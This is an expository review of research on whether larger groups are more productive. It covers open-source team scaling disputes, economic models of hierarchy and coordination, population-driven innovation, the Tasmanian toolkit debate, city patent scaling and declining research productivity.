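They offered two explanations. One is that a developer's change may prompt work by others, because it contains a bug to fix or makes a new feature possible. The other is that contributions are extremely unequal, and a larger group is more likely to include somebody exceptionally productive. Suppose the proportion of developers who make more than x commits falls as x^(−μ), with μ below 1. The largest contribution among c developers then typically grows as c^(1/μ), and it is so large that the total grows at the same rate.

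The second explanation involves no cooperation. A nominal group of programmers working on unrelated projects would show the same superlinear scaling if their output were added up, so an exponent above 1 does not by itself show that working together makes people more productive. Unequal contributions do not seem to explain everything, though. For Apache, Sornette and colleagues estimated μ at 0.92, which predicts an exponent of about 1.09, well short of the 1.5 they measured.

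Part of the rest may come from deadlines. In the week before a release, more developers are likely to be active and each to be busier. Output per person would then rise with the number of active people even if they had no effect on each other. Comparing time windows within a project cannot separate this effect from real cooperation.

Sornette and colleagues also found that the effect weakened as projects grew. They associated superlinear output with projects of no more than 30 to 40 developers in total, and suggested that coordination costs offset the benefits in larger ones.

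In 2016, Ingo Scholtes and colleagues found the opposite, that output per person fell as teams grew. They studied 58 projects, each with more than 50 developers and among the 100 most popular on GitHub, a website that hosts code. In the version of their analysis closest to that of Sornette's group, output per person fell with team size in all 58 projects.

The two groups had measured different things. Scholtes's group defined the team as everyone who had committed in the previous 295 days, and measured output as the number of characters changed. Maillart and Sornette summarised the results in their reply, *Aristotle vs. Ringelmann* (2016, final version 2019). Characters changed per team member fell roughly as team size to the power −0.86. Total output would then grow as team size to the power 0.14, so doubling the team would add only about 10 per cent. When Scholtes's group divided output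 by the developers active in the same week, the decline was less steep, with an exponent of −0.36, and team size explained only 8 per cent of the variation.

Larger teams can appear more or less productive per person depending on how a team is defined. In a hypothetical project with ten regular developers, two are active in quiet weeks and make 4 commits between them, while all ten are active in busy weeks and make 60. If only active developers are counted, five times as many people produce fifteen times as much, which is strongly superlinear. The following year, ten newcomers each fix one typo. If the team includes everyone who contributed in the past 295 days, it has doubled while its weekly output has barely changed. Output per person has therefore almost halved, even though no one's programming ability has changed.

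Maillart and Sornette objected to using averages when a few people do most of the work. They also pointed out that Scholtes's group had chosen only large projects, whereas 134 of their own 164 had fewer than 50 developers. They concluded that output grows faster than team size up to about 30 to 50 people working at the same time, and that the opposite may hold for larger projects.

Scholtes's group had also criticised the counting of commits. An active developer has by definition made at least one commit, so there are always at least as many commits as active developers, and the group argued that commits must therefore grow at least in proportion to developers. Maillart and Sornette showed that this does not follow. In their example, the most active developer makes 10 commits and each further developer makes fewer, so 5 developers make 32 commits and 25 make 86, which is only 2.7 times as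 many commits from five times as many people. Still, the minimum of one commit per developer limits how bad the results can look. If one active developer makes 10 commits, 100 active developers must make at least 100, so the exponent over that range cannot be lower than 0.5.

Counting characters also has problems, since a one-line security fix may take days of work and matter more than a thousand routine lines. Neither group measured how useful the software was.

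### A sample covering every team size

*Big Data = Big Insights?* (Gote, Mavrodiev and colleagues, 2022) sampled both small and large projects, which should help resolve the disagreement if it came from comparing one with the other. Scholtes was a co-author, so the study was not independent of the dispute. The researchers began with more than 125 million GitHub repositories and removed those that were personal, inactive, copied from elsewhere or not really software. Most of the remaining projects were tiny, so they sampled from ten bands of team size, from 2–4 people to 872–1,711. The final sample had 201 projects and more than 100,000 developers.

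They used eight measures of output, including commits, lines of code and the complexity of the changed code. On every measure, people in larger teams produced less on average. Doubling a team reduced output per person by 22 to 30 per cent.

Even with a loss of that size, a team twice as large produces 1.4 to 1.56 times as much in total, because each person still produces 70 to 78 per cent as much. The corresponding scaling exponents are about 0.48 to 0.64. These results therefore support diminishing returns, but they give no sign that larger teams produce less in total.

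The 22 to 30 per cent figure also assumes a constant pattern of collaboration, because Gote and colleagues controlled for how many other people's code each developer edited and how much of the editing was of somebody else's code. Those patterns change as a team grows, so estimates without these controls seem to better describe how large and small teams differ. They imply that output per person falls by about 13 to 21 per cent with each doubling of team size, so total output rises by a factor of 1.58 to 1.74. A team ten times as large would then produce about 4.6 to 6.3 times as much.

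These figures are hard to reconcile with the pairwise model. With c = 0.02, going from 25 people to 50 would cut output from 13 to 1. For a team of 1,000 to produce anything, each channel would have to take up less than about two and a half minutes a week. Raymond's objection to Brooks looks right on this point, because people in large projects apparently do not deal with everyone. The number of colleagues whose code a developer edited rose with team size in smaller teams, but levelled off at around 50 developers.

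Output per person was still lower in the larger teams, but coordination may not be the reason. Gote and colleagues counted anyone who had contributed code within a 42-week window as a full member. Popular projects probably attract more casual contributors, who would lower the average without slowing anybody down. But developers also produced less in teams where they edited other people's code more, as one would expect if understanding a colleague's work takes time.

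Gote and colleagues also found some evidence of a best team size. On two of the eight measures, output per person peaked at 7 or 19 people, but the peaks disappeared when they accounted for collaboration. They warned against reading much into the exact numbers. Total output can also keep rising after output per person has peaked. Gote and colleagues left out the Linux kernel, probably the best-known large open-source project, because they could not process all of its commits.

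### How much of the dispute was about measurement

Both sides had blamed the choice of projects for their disagreement. Gut and Goldman tested this by rebuilding both methods and applying each to the other group's projects. The table shows how many projects came out as superlinear.

| Method | Sornette's projects | Scholtes's projects |
|---|---|---|
| Sornette's, as reconstructed | 147 of 148 | 55 of 58 |
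| Sornette's, without the significance filter | 134 of 148 | 42 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, as reconstructed | 29 of 159 | 0 of 58 |
| Scholtes's, without the first 330 days | 65 of 150 | 11 of 57 |

The results depended far more on the choice of method than on the choice of projects. Sornette's method showed superlinear output in nearly all of the large projects that Scholtes's group had used as evidence against it, while Scholtes's method showed sublinear output in most of the small ones.

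Gut and Goldman found a likely source of bias in each method. They could reproduce the exponents of Sornette's group only by discarding every 250-day period in which team size and output were not significantly related at the 1 per cent level, a filter they had not known about when they began repeating the analysis. This filter tests whether the exponent differs from 0, but the dispute was over whether it is above 1. Periods in which extra people added little or nothing have exponents near 0, so the filter tends to remove the periods that count against superlinear output. Without it, the average exponent fell by about 15 per cent.

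Scholtes's method mismeasured productivity at the start of projects, because developers often write a lot of code privately and upload it when they publish the project. The record then shows a tiny team producing a large amount in its first weeks, which makes later, larger teams look unproductive by comparison. Removing each project's first 330 days increased the number of superlinear projects from 29 to 65 in one sample and from 0 to 11 in the other.

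The two original studies, as reconstructed, differed by 99 percentage points in the share of projects they classed as superlinear. When both corrections were made and the methods were applied to the same projects, the difference was still about 49 points. Much of the remaining difference probably comes from how the two methods define a team, although Gut and Goldman did not test the effect of window length.

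Two literature reviews, covering 121 and 99 publications, found that larger teams were slightly or moderately less productive per person. An analysis of company projects by Lavazza and colleagues mostly found no clear effect of scale on productivity.

Another study, by Murić and colleagues, did find that output grew faster than team size in GitHub projects with fewer than 20 contributors, though the effect began to weaken above ten. They calculated an effective team size, which equals the number of people if everyone does the same amount of work and is smaller if a few people do most of it. If one person in a team of ten does 91 per cent of the work and the others do 1 per cent each, the effective size is about 1.6. Productivity was higher in teams with a smaller effective size. Gut and Goldman noted that such teams resemble Brooks's surgical team.

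### Why team size is not a test of Brooks's law

Brooks's law is about how adding people to a late project affects its finishing date, so even a perfect measurement of how output varies with team size would not settle whether he was right. Schweik and English quote Erik Troan of the Linux company Red Hat, who doubted that a rule about late projects could apply to development with so little scheduling. They replied that Brooks's real point was the difficulty of coordinating large groups. That is a reasonable reading of his argument about communication, but it omits the claim about lateness that made the law distinctive.

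A large team may work well because its members joined gradually and had years to learn the code, while a team of the same size might do very badly if half its members had just joined. Studies that average output over 42 weeks could miss a month of low output during training. The open-source developers in these studies also mostly chose when to join and what to work on, whereas a company moving staff onto a failing project may not let them choose either.

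If late projects tend to receive extra staff, large teams will often be late even when the extra people helped, so a link between team size and lateness would not by itself show that adding people caused the delay. Abdel-Hamid and Madnick argued in 1990 that Brooks's law does not hold for every project, and Schweik and English suggest it might fail when newcomers are exceptionally skilled. The arithmetic of Brooks's own example also allows exceptions when enough work remains. A direct test would add people to a randomly chosen subset of late projects and compare their finish times with those of the rest.

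## How hierarchy and specialisation reduce coordination costs, 1992 to 2000

Some companies and government departments employ more than a hundred thousand people, far too many for everyone to communicate with everyone else and still have time to work. These organisations still function, mainly because most of their employees never deal with each other. Between 1992 and 2000, economists built several models of how organisations avoid that contact and what they lose by avoiding it. The models draw on two older ideas, one about prices and one about modules.

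### Prices and modules

In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that nobody could collect all the knowledge an economy uses, because it is scattered among separate people. Prices let those people act on each other's knowledge. In his example, tin becomes scarcer because somebody has found a new use for it or a source of supply has disappeared. Buyers see the price rise and use less tin, without needing to know why or talk to anyone at a mine. A thousand buyers who each watch one price need a thousand links, while a thousand people who all consulted each other would need 499,500.

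A price also carries very little information. When tin becomes more expensive, a manufacturer has a reason to use less of it but doesn't learn how to design a can without it. People designing a bridge together mostly need to exchange information about how to design it, and no market puts a price on that information.

The economist and psychologist Herbert Simon described another way to reduce coordination in 1962. He called a system nearly decomposable if its components interact strongly within each part and only weakly between parts. Suppose 50 people form ten teams of five, with a channel between every two people in a team and one channel between every two teams. Each team has 10 channels and there are 45 between teams, for a total of 145, compared with 1,225 if all 50 people talked to each other. If each channel takes up 2 per cent of two people's time, the 50 people produce about as much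 as 44 people who spend no time coordinating. This works only if the task splits into parts that rarely affect each other, and finding such a split can be a large part of the work.

### From a web to a tree

A reporting tree saves even more. Everyone except the person at the top has one boss, so n people need only n−1 channels. If each channel again takes a fraction c of both people's time, then

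output = n − 2c(n−1).

| People | Output if everyone is linked (c = 0.02) | Output of a tree (c = 0.02) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.2 | 9.6 |
| 25 | 13.0 | 24.0 |
| 50 | 1.0 | 48.0 |
| 1,000 | none | 960 |
| 100,000 | none | 96,000 |

In the tree, each newcomer adds 0.96 of a person's work no matter how many people are already there, so output keeps rising as people join. Larger societies tend to have more layers. In *Computational foundations of the human world*, Hamilton, Yadav and colleagues (2026) describe hunter-gatherer groups of a few dozen people with hardly any hierarchy, farming communities of hundreds, often with two tiers, and city-states of thousands with many more tiers.

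The formula is too optimistic, because it counts only the time people spend talking, leaving out the time they spend waiting, and assumes that messages arrive intact. If every manager has seven subordinates, seven levels are enough for 137,257 people. News from the bottom passes through six links to reach the top, and two people at the bottom of different branches may be twelve links apart. If each manager condenses seven one-page reports into a single page, the person at the top reads seven pages that summarise 117,649 pages written at the bottom.

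Giving each manager 49 subordinates would cut the levels to four and the links to three. But each middle manager would have 50 channels, including the one to their own boss, and at 2 per cent each these would take up all of their time. Flattening a tree therefore makes it faster but can overload its managers.

Summaries also lose more of some kinds of information than others. In *Organizational Economics with Cognitive Costs*, a survey of these models, Garicano and Prat (2011) consider a salesman who passes clients' problems to an engineer using a small set of agreed words. The best code has precise words for common problems and vague ones for rare problems. In the most lopsided version of their two-word example, the vague word covers about 61 per cent of the possible problems but is used only 37 per cent of the time. This is efficient on average, but unusual news, which may be what senior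 managers most need, reaches them in the vaguest form.

### Becker and Murphy on the limits of specialisation

Adam Smith thought that the size of the market was the main limit on the division of labour. Becker and Murphy (1994, first published in 1992) argued in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* that the cost of combining specialists' work usually limits it more.

In their model, a product requires a continuous range of tasks, and all of them have to be done. Workers start out identical. In a team of n, each worker takes on 1/n of the tasks and divides their time between learning those tasks and doing them. Someone with fewer tasks has more time to master each one. Output per person, before any coordination costs, is then

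B = A·H^γ·n^θ,

where H is general knowledge, A is the level of technology, γ is how strongly general knowledge raises output, and θ is how much practice at a task improves performance. Total output grows as n^(1+θ), so specialisation alone would make scaling superlinear. Left to itself, the whole market would become one team.

Becker and Murphy then subtract a coordination cost per person, λn^β, which rises with team size n, where β is larger than θ. For illustration, suppose A·H^γ = 1, θ = 0.5, β = 1 and λ = 0.05.

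| Team size | Gain per person | Coordination cost per person | Net output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.95 |
| 25 | 5 | 1.25 | 3.75 |
| 100 | 10 | 5 | 5 |
| 225 | 15 | 11.25 | 3.75 |
| 400 | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The best team size is 100, where adding one more specialist would raise the coordination cost per person by as much as the gain. A thousand workers should therefore form ten teams. If λ halves, the best size rises to 400 and net output per person doubles to 10. Greater knowledge also makes larger teams worthwhile, and Becker and Murphy used this to explain why specialisation has grown. They reported that probably no more than 15 per cent of nineteenth-century physicians were specialists, compared with more than 75 per cent of American physicians by the time they wrote.

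Becker and Murphy's "team" can extend across many firms. Its coordination costs include shirking, disputes over shares and misleading information, as well as the time people spend talking. Becker and Murphy thought these costs would be lower where prices work well, which would give people more reason to acquire specialised knowledge.

Becker and Murphy's evidence consists mostly of examples. Most paediatricians do not specialise in one childhood disease, because parents often don't know what is wrong and would have to take the child to several doctors. Market size cannot explain this, since a large city has many paediatricians with much the same skills. Nor does it explain why Smith's pin factories did not merge and divide the work more finely. Becker and Murphy admitted that such cases could have other explanations, such as specialists differing in quality or serving separate local markets.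 Their model cannot settle which explanation is right, because it assumes that coordination costs rise with team size rather than deriving this from what team members do.

### Radner's network of processors

In *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, Radner (1993) modelled the work of the managers who coordinate a firm. He treated them as information processors with limited capacity, and judged an organisation by how many managers it needed and how long it took to turn incoming information into a decision.

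Schulte and Grüner (2003), in *Speed and Quality of Collective Decision Making, I*, explain his fastest design using the choice of a best project. Suppose eight managers have 64 proposals to consider, and each can deal with one proposal a day. They start with eight proposals each, and after eight days each has one favourite. Four of the managers then hand their favourites to the other four, who spend a day comparing them with their own. Two of those four hand theirs on, and then one of the last two does, so the firm has its decision after 11 days. In general, N items and P managers take

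N/P + log₂P

units of time. The top manager ends up with three direct subordinates, one of whom has no staff while another has two subordinates of their own. This looks untidy on an organisation chart, but it is fast because senior managers process raw proposals too instead of waiting for reports.

Schulte and Grüner extended the model to let managers make mistakes. The last column below shows the results of their formulas when managers pick the worse of two proposals 10 per cent of the time.

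| Organisation | Days to choose from 64 proposals | Chance of choosing the best |
|---|---|---|
| One manager | 64 | 14% |
| Fastest tree, 8 managers | 11 | 47% |
| Fastest tree, 32 managers | 7 | 53% |
| One boss with 8 subordinates | 16 | 42% |
| One boss with 64 subordinates | 65 | 14% |

The boss with 64 subordinates takes a day longer than a manager working alone and does no better, because one person still has to judge every proposal. In the 32-manager tree, the best proposal has to win only six comparisons, while a lone manager who works through the pile in order may have to judge it correctly dozens of times. But this advantage comes more from the procedure than from the number of people. Managers in the model can remember only one proposal at a time, and one person with a notebook could run the same knockout tournament alone, more slowly but just as accurately.

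Hiring more managers shortens the delay only up to a point. Even with unlimited managers, combining N items takes at least 1 + log₂N steps, which is 7 for 64 items and about 21 for a million. Radner (1996), in *Bounded Rationality, Indeterminacy, and the Theory of the Firm*, called this the "iron law of delay". He added that the general claim, that delay must grow without limit as problems get larger, is closer to a folk theorem than a proven result.

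The minimum delay grows only logarithmically, but achieving it takes many managers. Processing a million items in 21 steps requires about half a million managers, while 65,000 managers would need 32 steps. Radner also reported that more than a third, or even half, of employees in American firms processed information or supported those who did. Not all of that work is coordination, but the share is far higher than the 4 per cent of working time that the simple tree formula implies.

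Delay does most harm when conditions change quickly. In *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, Van Zandt and Radner (1999) studied a firm that repeatedly forecasts its total demand from many sales offices. Combining the figures takes time, so using the latest data from one office limits how much recent data the firm can use from the others. A large firm cannot avoid this problem by operating like several small firms, because it would still have to combine their forecasts. If it stopped making joint decisions, it would really be several firms.

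According to Van Zandt and Radner, large firms have advantages that may outweigh the delay, depending on the statistical assumptions. A large firm can use older data where little has changed, spread its risks, and apply what it learns about one market to others. They acknowledged that there was little evidence beyond case studies, and that some of it seemed to conflict with the theory. Faster information technology should reduce delay and so allow larger firms, but a 1994 study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues had linked information technology to smaller firms. Van Zandt and Radner suggested that the technology might also make each firm's competitors move faster.

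### Garicano's hierarchy of problem solvers

The managers in Radner's model all have the same skills. In Luis Garicano's 2000 model, a hierarchy exists because knowledge is costly to acquire and people cannot easily tell who has the answer to a problem. Production workers learn to handle the common problems and pass everything else up to someone who knows more.

Suppose 200 workers each meet one problem a day and can solve the most common 80 per cent. They pass the other 40 to advisers, who each need a tenth of a day per problem, so four advisers can handle them all. The advisers can solve the most common 95 per cent of all problems, which leaves 10 a day for a single top expert, who can solve the most common 99 per cent of all problems. Together, these 205 people solve 198 problems a day, compared with 160 for the 200 workers alone.

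The firm could get the same result by training every worker to the top expert's standard, but each worker would then use the rarest part of that training about once in 25 days, while the top expert uses it eight times a day. Experts are worth training because the hierarchy sends them the hard problems and leaves the easy ones to others.

Information technology can make workers in such an organisation more or less reliant on experts. If asking for help becomes easier, workers need to learn less and each expert can serve more of them. If learning becomes easier, for example because of a searchable manual, workers solve more problems on the spot and ask less often. The model also applies only when people don't know in advance which expert a problem needs. Someone with a broken leg can go straight to an orthopaedic surgeon and doesn't need a chain of increasingly knowledgeable doctors.

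The model has had more empirical support than the other two. In *The Return to Knowledge Hierarchies*, Garicano and Hubbard fitted a version of it to the earnings and organisation of American lawyers and estimated that working in hierarchies raised the lawyers' output by at least 30 per cent. That figure relies on the model to estimate what they would have produced without hierarchies. In *Knowledge-based Hierarchies*, Garicano and Rossi-Hansberg concluded that early studies had confirmed many of the main predictions, although they had helped to build the theory they were reviewing. Hierarchies can also emerge without a human designer. In Zarov, Course and colleagues' *Avalon-M1* (2026), lead roles rose from about 1 to 11 per cent of hires while organisations of AI agents were being trained on software-building tasks.

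### What has to fit in one head

These models explain how a group can process far more than one person, but they give much less reason to expect the group to understand something that no member could. In an earlier version of *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale*, the benefit of hiring more administrators for a given task is finishing it sooner. In Garicano's model, ten times as many people solve ten times as many problems and still fail on the same 1 per cent. A larger firm can justify training its top expert in rarer problems, but only up to the limit of what one person can learn.

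Radner's method also needs a task that people can split into pieces and combine in any grouping, such as adding numbers or finding the largest. A branch can report a subtotal instead of all its sales figures, and the grand total will still be right. Many inferences can't be made this way. Suppose a pump fails only in cold weather with a new supplier's seal and a certain lubricant. The purchasing department knows about the seal, the factory knows about the lubricant, and a regional office knows where the failures happened. Each fact looks routine by itself, so a manager might leave it out of a summary.

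Suppose three facts that matter only in combination start in different divisions, six links below the only manager those divisions share. If each person in the chain recognises a fact as worth passing on nine times out of ten, the chance that all three arrive is 0.9^18, or about 15 per cent. Nine in ten is probably optimistic, because nobody below that manager has seen all three facts together. Direct links between divisions would help, but somebody would have to know which divisions to connect.

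Pilgrim and colleagues describe the underlying constraint in animal groups. One bird's brain cannot work directly on information held in another's, so the birds have to signal, and signals that carry more information are more prone to error. For people, this implies that an insight that depends on seeing many facts together can draw on only as many facts as one person can take in. This limit is inferred from how the models work, and nobody in this literature measured it. One partial remedy is for one person to learn more. Becker and Murphy noted that some economists take law degrees, which saves them from coordinating with a lawyer. Far fewer health economists train as doctors, because a medical degree costs so much more.

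People can also do part of the work outside their heads. Hamilton and colleagues describe writing as an external memory that lets a society reuse solutions. A written calculation can have thousands of steps, even if its author attends to only a few at a time. An instrument can turn a million measurements into a graph that someone can read at a glance. Software could search the pump maker's records for combinations of parts that fail together. These tools let each thing a person considers stand for much more, though they don't increase how much the person can consider at once.

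This reply seems right, and it makes the limit set by what one person can hold in mind much less strict than it first appears. About a hundred mathematicians classified the finite simple groups, the building blocks of finite symmetry, in hundreds of papers. Few people, if any, have held the entire proof in mind. But the problem split into cases that different people could settle separately, and in 1972 Daniel Gorenstein set out a programme for doing so that was short enough for one person to follow. If a problem has no such plan, or the plan is too complicated for anyone to grasp, better notes may not be enough.

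## Whether larger populations and research communities solve more problems, 1993 to 2026

Unlike the mathematicians who classified the finite simple groups, a whole society usually has no plan for dividing the work. People try things for their own reasons, and others copy what works. Copying takes far less coordination than joint work, so a very large population might keep getting better at solving problems as it grows, even at sizes where a single organisation would spend most of its time coordinating.

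### More people, more ideas

Kremer (1993), in *Population Growth and Technological Change*, turned this argument into a simple model. Once one person has had an idea, everybody can use it, and having it costs the same however many people do. If each person has the same small chance of inventing something, twice as many people will produce twice as many inventions, and everyone can use them all. Kremer wrote this as

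growth rate of technology = g·p,

where p is population and g is each person's research productivity.

In the other half of the model, technology limits population. Output is A·p^α, where A is the level of technology. Land is fixed, so α is below 1 and each extra worker adds less than the last. Whenever income per person rises above a subsistence level, population grows until income falls back to it. If α is two-thirds, doubling A lets the same land support eight times as many people. Combining the two halves gives

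growth rate of population = g·p/(1−α).

In Kremer's model, the growth rate rises with population, whereas in exponential growth it stays constant, so the population would become infinite on a finite date. Kremer argues that this hasn't happened because technology eventually grew faster than population, and people who became rich enough had fewer children.

Population growth did accelerate over the long run. By Kremer's figures, world population grew by less than 0.00073 per cent a year from 200,000 BC to 10,000 BC, by 0.037 per cent a year from then until the year 1, and by 0.073 per cent a year until 1600. In the 1960s, with more than three billion people alive, it grew by about 2 per cent a year. But the growth rate did not always keep pace with population size. Population was 34 times as large in the year 1 as in 5000 BC, yet its growth rate had not doubled.

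Kremer's inventors are in effect a nominal group whose results everybody can copy for free. Nobody in the model spends time hearing about an idea, judging it or combining it with another. The model therefore shows what a larger population could achieve if coordination took no time or effort.

### Regions that the sea cut off

A proper test of the model needs populations that could not learn from each other. Modern countries are unsuitable because ideas cross borders. Kremer pointed out that Belgium had fewer people than Zaire but could use technology from all over the world. At the end of the last ice age, around 10,000 BC, rising seas flooded the land bridges and cut some populations off from each other.

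| Region | Land area (million km²) | People around 1500 (millions) | People per km² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old World | 84.0 | 407 | 4.85 |
| Americas | 38.4 | 14 | 0.36 |
| Australia | 7.7 | 0.2 | 0.026 |
| Tasmania | 0.068 | 0.001–0.005 | 0.018–0.074 |

If the regions started with similar technology and population density, the larger ones had more inventors and should have advanced faster. By 1500 the Old World had the most advanced technology, followed by the Americas, where the Aztecs and Maya had cities and calendars. Next came the hunter-gatherers of mainland Australia, and then the Tasmanians, who lacked even the boomerang and the spear-thrower. On tiny Flinders Island nearby, the last inhabitants died out about 4,000 years after the sea cut the island off. Kremer calculated that if technology had nothing to do with initial population, the chance of the first four regions falling in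 this order would be 1 in 24, or 1 in 120 with Flinders Island included.

Those odds make the evidence look stronger than it is. A larger landmass also has more kinds of plants and animals to domesticate, which may have helped its people in addition to their having more inventors. Kremer's model also fits the order of the population densities better than the sizes of the differences between them. When he set research productivity high enough for the Old World to reach its actual density in 1500, the model gave the Americas 0.056 people per square kilometre, about a sixth of the estimate in the table. It did correctly predict almost no growth in Australia and Tasmania.

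### Tasmania and the collective brain

Tasmanians may have lost skills as well as failing to gain them. Henrich (2004), in *Demography and Cultural Evolution*, reported that their toolkit had only about 24 items when Europeans arrived, while Aboriginal Australians across the strait had nearly all of those plus hundreds of specialised tools. Between 7,000 and 4,000 years ago, the number of stone tools for every bone tool at one Tasmanian site rose from three to fifteen. Bone tools disappeared from the record about 3,500 years ago.

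Henrich explained this with a model in which everybody in a generation tries to copy the most skilled person in the one before. Most copies are worse than the original, but a few people do better through luck or experiment, and a larger group is more likely to include one of them. If L is the most likely shortfall of a copy and s is how widely copies vary, then

change in average skill per generation = −L + s(0.577 + ln N),

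where N is the number of people learning from each other.

A skill holds steady when the right-hand side is zero. That takes about 83 learners if L is five times s, about 616 if L is seven times s, and about 4,550 if L is nine times s. A population that shrank from 4,550 learners to 616 would slowly lose its hardest skills and keep the easier ones. Size matters much less here than in Kremer's model, because N enters only through its logarithm. Going from 1,000 learners to 10,000 adds the same amount to progress per generation as going from 100 to 1,000.

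Vaesen, Collard and colleagues (2016), in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity*, disputed both the model and the history. They argued that people in small societies learn mostly from their parents, and that population size makes no difference if everyone learns only that way. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues replied in *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution* that the 2004 paper had already allowed for this. If people copy the best person a tenth of the time and their parents otherwise, skill changes a tenth as fast, but the population needed to maintain it stays the same. The reply seems right as long as people sometimes copy the most skilled.

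The archaeological objection is harder to answer. According to Vaesen and colleagues, bone points are the only artefacts that Tasmanians are known to have stopped making, and making one took little more than breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on something rough. Tasmanians went on to make bark canoes, woven baskets and waterproof shelters, which are harder to make. If a shrinking pool of learners had been the cause, canoes should have disappeared first. Henrich and colleagues deferred Tasmania to a separate paper and wrote that little in the theory depends on it. They may be right, but Tasmania, the theory's best-known example, is then weak evidence for it.

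Comparisons between societies have produced conflicting results. *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013) found that larger populations had more tools, and more complex ones, among 40 farming and herding groups. Vaesen and colleagues counted eight studies that had tested population size alongside at least one rival explanation, such as environmental risk, and six of these found no effect of population. Henrich and colleagues objected that the negative studies used census counts, when the relevant number is how many people share information, including neighbours. This is a fair reading of the theory, but until somebody measures those contacts, its defenders can attribute any negative result to them.

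The wider idea is that a society works as a "collective brain". *Paradox of diversity in the collective brain* describes innovation as depending on how much people interact, how accurately they copy and how varied their practices are. An innovation then doesn't depend on a specific innovator, just as a thought doesn't depend on a specific neuron. People can also improve a tool without knowing why it works, by copying whichever version works best. Nobody has to understand the finished design, so it can be more complex than one person could hold in mind. This probably helps only where people can see which version is better and where each small change is useful by itself.

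Having more people to copy can also hinder improvement. In an experiment reported in *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, people made paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four earlier participants. Larger groups contained better planes to copy, but flight distance improved over the generations only among people who saw one person's work. An exploratory analysis suggested that those who saw more had too much to remember to copy selectively. Martens replied that prestige might have shown people whom to copy. In *Reply to Martens*, Fay, De Kleine and colleagues (2019) called that plausible but said it needed more evidence.

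### Patents in large cities

Modern cities seem to support the argument that larger populations solve more problems. In 2007 Luís Bettencourt and colleagues reported that the number of new patents in American metropolitan areas scaled with population to the power of about 1.27. On that estimate, a city twice as large produces 2.4 times as many patents, or about a fifth more per resident.

A companion study found that large cities had more inventors per resident, but that these inventors were no more productive than inventors elsewhere. This superlinear scaling therefore may not mean that big cities make people more inventive. If inventors move to big cities for jobs, the cities gain patents that other places lose, and the national total may not rise.

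The exponent also depends on where a city's boundary is drawn. Suppose a town of 100,000 people produces 20 patents a year and a city of a million produces 370, which gives an exponent of 1.27. Now extend the city's boundary to include a commuter belt of another million people who produce 30 patents. The city now has 20 times the town's population and 20 times its patents, so the exponent is exactly 1, although everyone is producing as many patents as before. In 2015, Elsa Arcaute and colleagues redrew the cities of England and Wales using many different thresholds for density and commuting. Most measures of urban activity grew roughly in proportion to population under any of these boundaries. For the other measures, the exponent varied considerably with the boundary.

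Larger places are also organised differently. In their 2026 paper, Hamilton and colleagues argue that growing societies avoid being overwhelmed by coordination because they repeatedly change their institutions, their division of labour and who communicates with whom. They proposed this idea for research but did not test it, and they left open when such reorganisation makes problems easier to solve. If they are right, a curve fitted through villages, towns and cities shows how output grows when people add new institutions as the population grows. A village that gained a million residents without changing its institutions would presumably produce much less than the curve predicts.

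### More researchers for the same progress

Modern research provides the main evidence against Kremer's simple model. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares the growth rate of various technologies with the number of researchers working on them. Its best-known case is Moore's law, the doubling of the number of components on a computer chip roughly every two years. Maintaining that pace came to require more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. If technology's growth rate were proportional to the number of researchers, the doublings would have come more than 18 times as fast.

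A more general equation, which the economist Charles Jones had proposed in 1992 and Kremer discussed, can account for this:

growth rate of technology = g·p/A^(1−φ).

If φ is 1, this is Kremer's original equation. If φ is below 1, each advance makes the next percentage gain harder, so steady growth requires ever more researchers. For chips, φ is about 0.8, since the number of researchers rose 18-fold while density doubled about 21 times, a two-million-fold increase. That is fairly close to Kremer's value of 1, but the small difference accounts for the 18-fold rise in researchers over four decades.

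Research productivity looks worse for the American economy as a whole, where Bloom and colleagues estimated that it had fallen by a factor of about 41 since the 1930s. According to the blog Nintil, a 2020 follow-up by Böing and Hünermund used the same method and also found the pattern outside the United States.

How large the decline looks depends on how productivity is measured. A commentary on the Equitable Growth website questioned why constant exponential growth should be the benchmark. The twenty-first doubling of a chip's components adds about a million times as many as the first did, so productivity rose enormously when measured by components added per researcher. Percentage growth is the right measure for judging whether living standards can keep rising at the same rate, but neither measure counts the problems researchers solved.

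Chip research now employs 18 times as many people as it did in the 1970s, but the researchers of the 1970s were working on 1970s chips. Under Jones's equation, a team the size of theirs would increase chip density today at about an eighteenth of the current rate. The chip figures therefore do not imply a scaling exponent of zero, which would mean that the additional researchers achieved nothing.

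### The burden of knowledge

Later advances might require more research effort because people have to learn more before they can make them. Benjamin Jones, who is not the Jones of the previous equation, made this argument in 2009 and called it the burden of knowledge. New researchers can respond by training for longer or by learning a narrower area and relying on collaborators to cover the rest. Jones tested the idea on American inventors. Later inventors were older when they first patented, moved between fields less and worked in larger teams. Specialisation and teamwork were also greater in fields with more prior knowledge to learn.

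Longer training can explain only a small part of the decline in research productivity. Someone who starts independent work at 30 instead of 25 and retires at 65 loses five years out of 40, or an eighth of a career. Even if those were the most productive years, the loss would be far less than a factor of 18. Narrower expertise could matter more because, as in Becker and Murphy's model, specialists have to coordinate on problems that one person could once handle.

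### Small teams, large teams and the disruption index

Larger research teams also seem to do a different kind of work. In 2019 Lingfei Wu, Dashun Wang and James Evans analysed more than 65 million papers, patents and software products. They found that small teams tended to disrupt existing work and large teams to develop it. They measured this with a disruption index,

D = (a − b)/(a + b + c),

where a is the number of later papers that cite a given paper but none of its references, b is the number that cite both, and c is the number that cite only its references. If 6 later papers cite only the new paper, 2 cite both and 12 cite only the references, D is 0.2. A positive score suggests that the paper has replaced the work it was built on.

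A large team can succeed and still score low. The first detection of gravitational waves took about a thousand people and confirmed a prediction Einstein had made a century earlier, so later papers naturally cite older work alongside it. Some of small teams' high scores may also come from the fields they work in. *Quantifying the rise and fall of scientific fields*, which covers 1.5 million preprints, found that small teams of early-career researchers are typical of young fields, where there is less established work to cite. But Wu and colleagues reported that topic accounted for only a small part of their result, and that most of it appeared when the same people moved between small and large teams.

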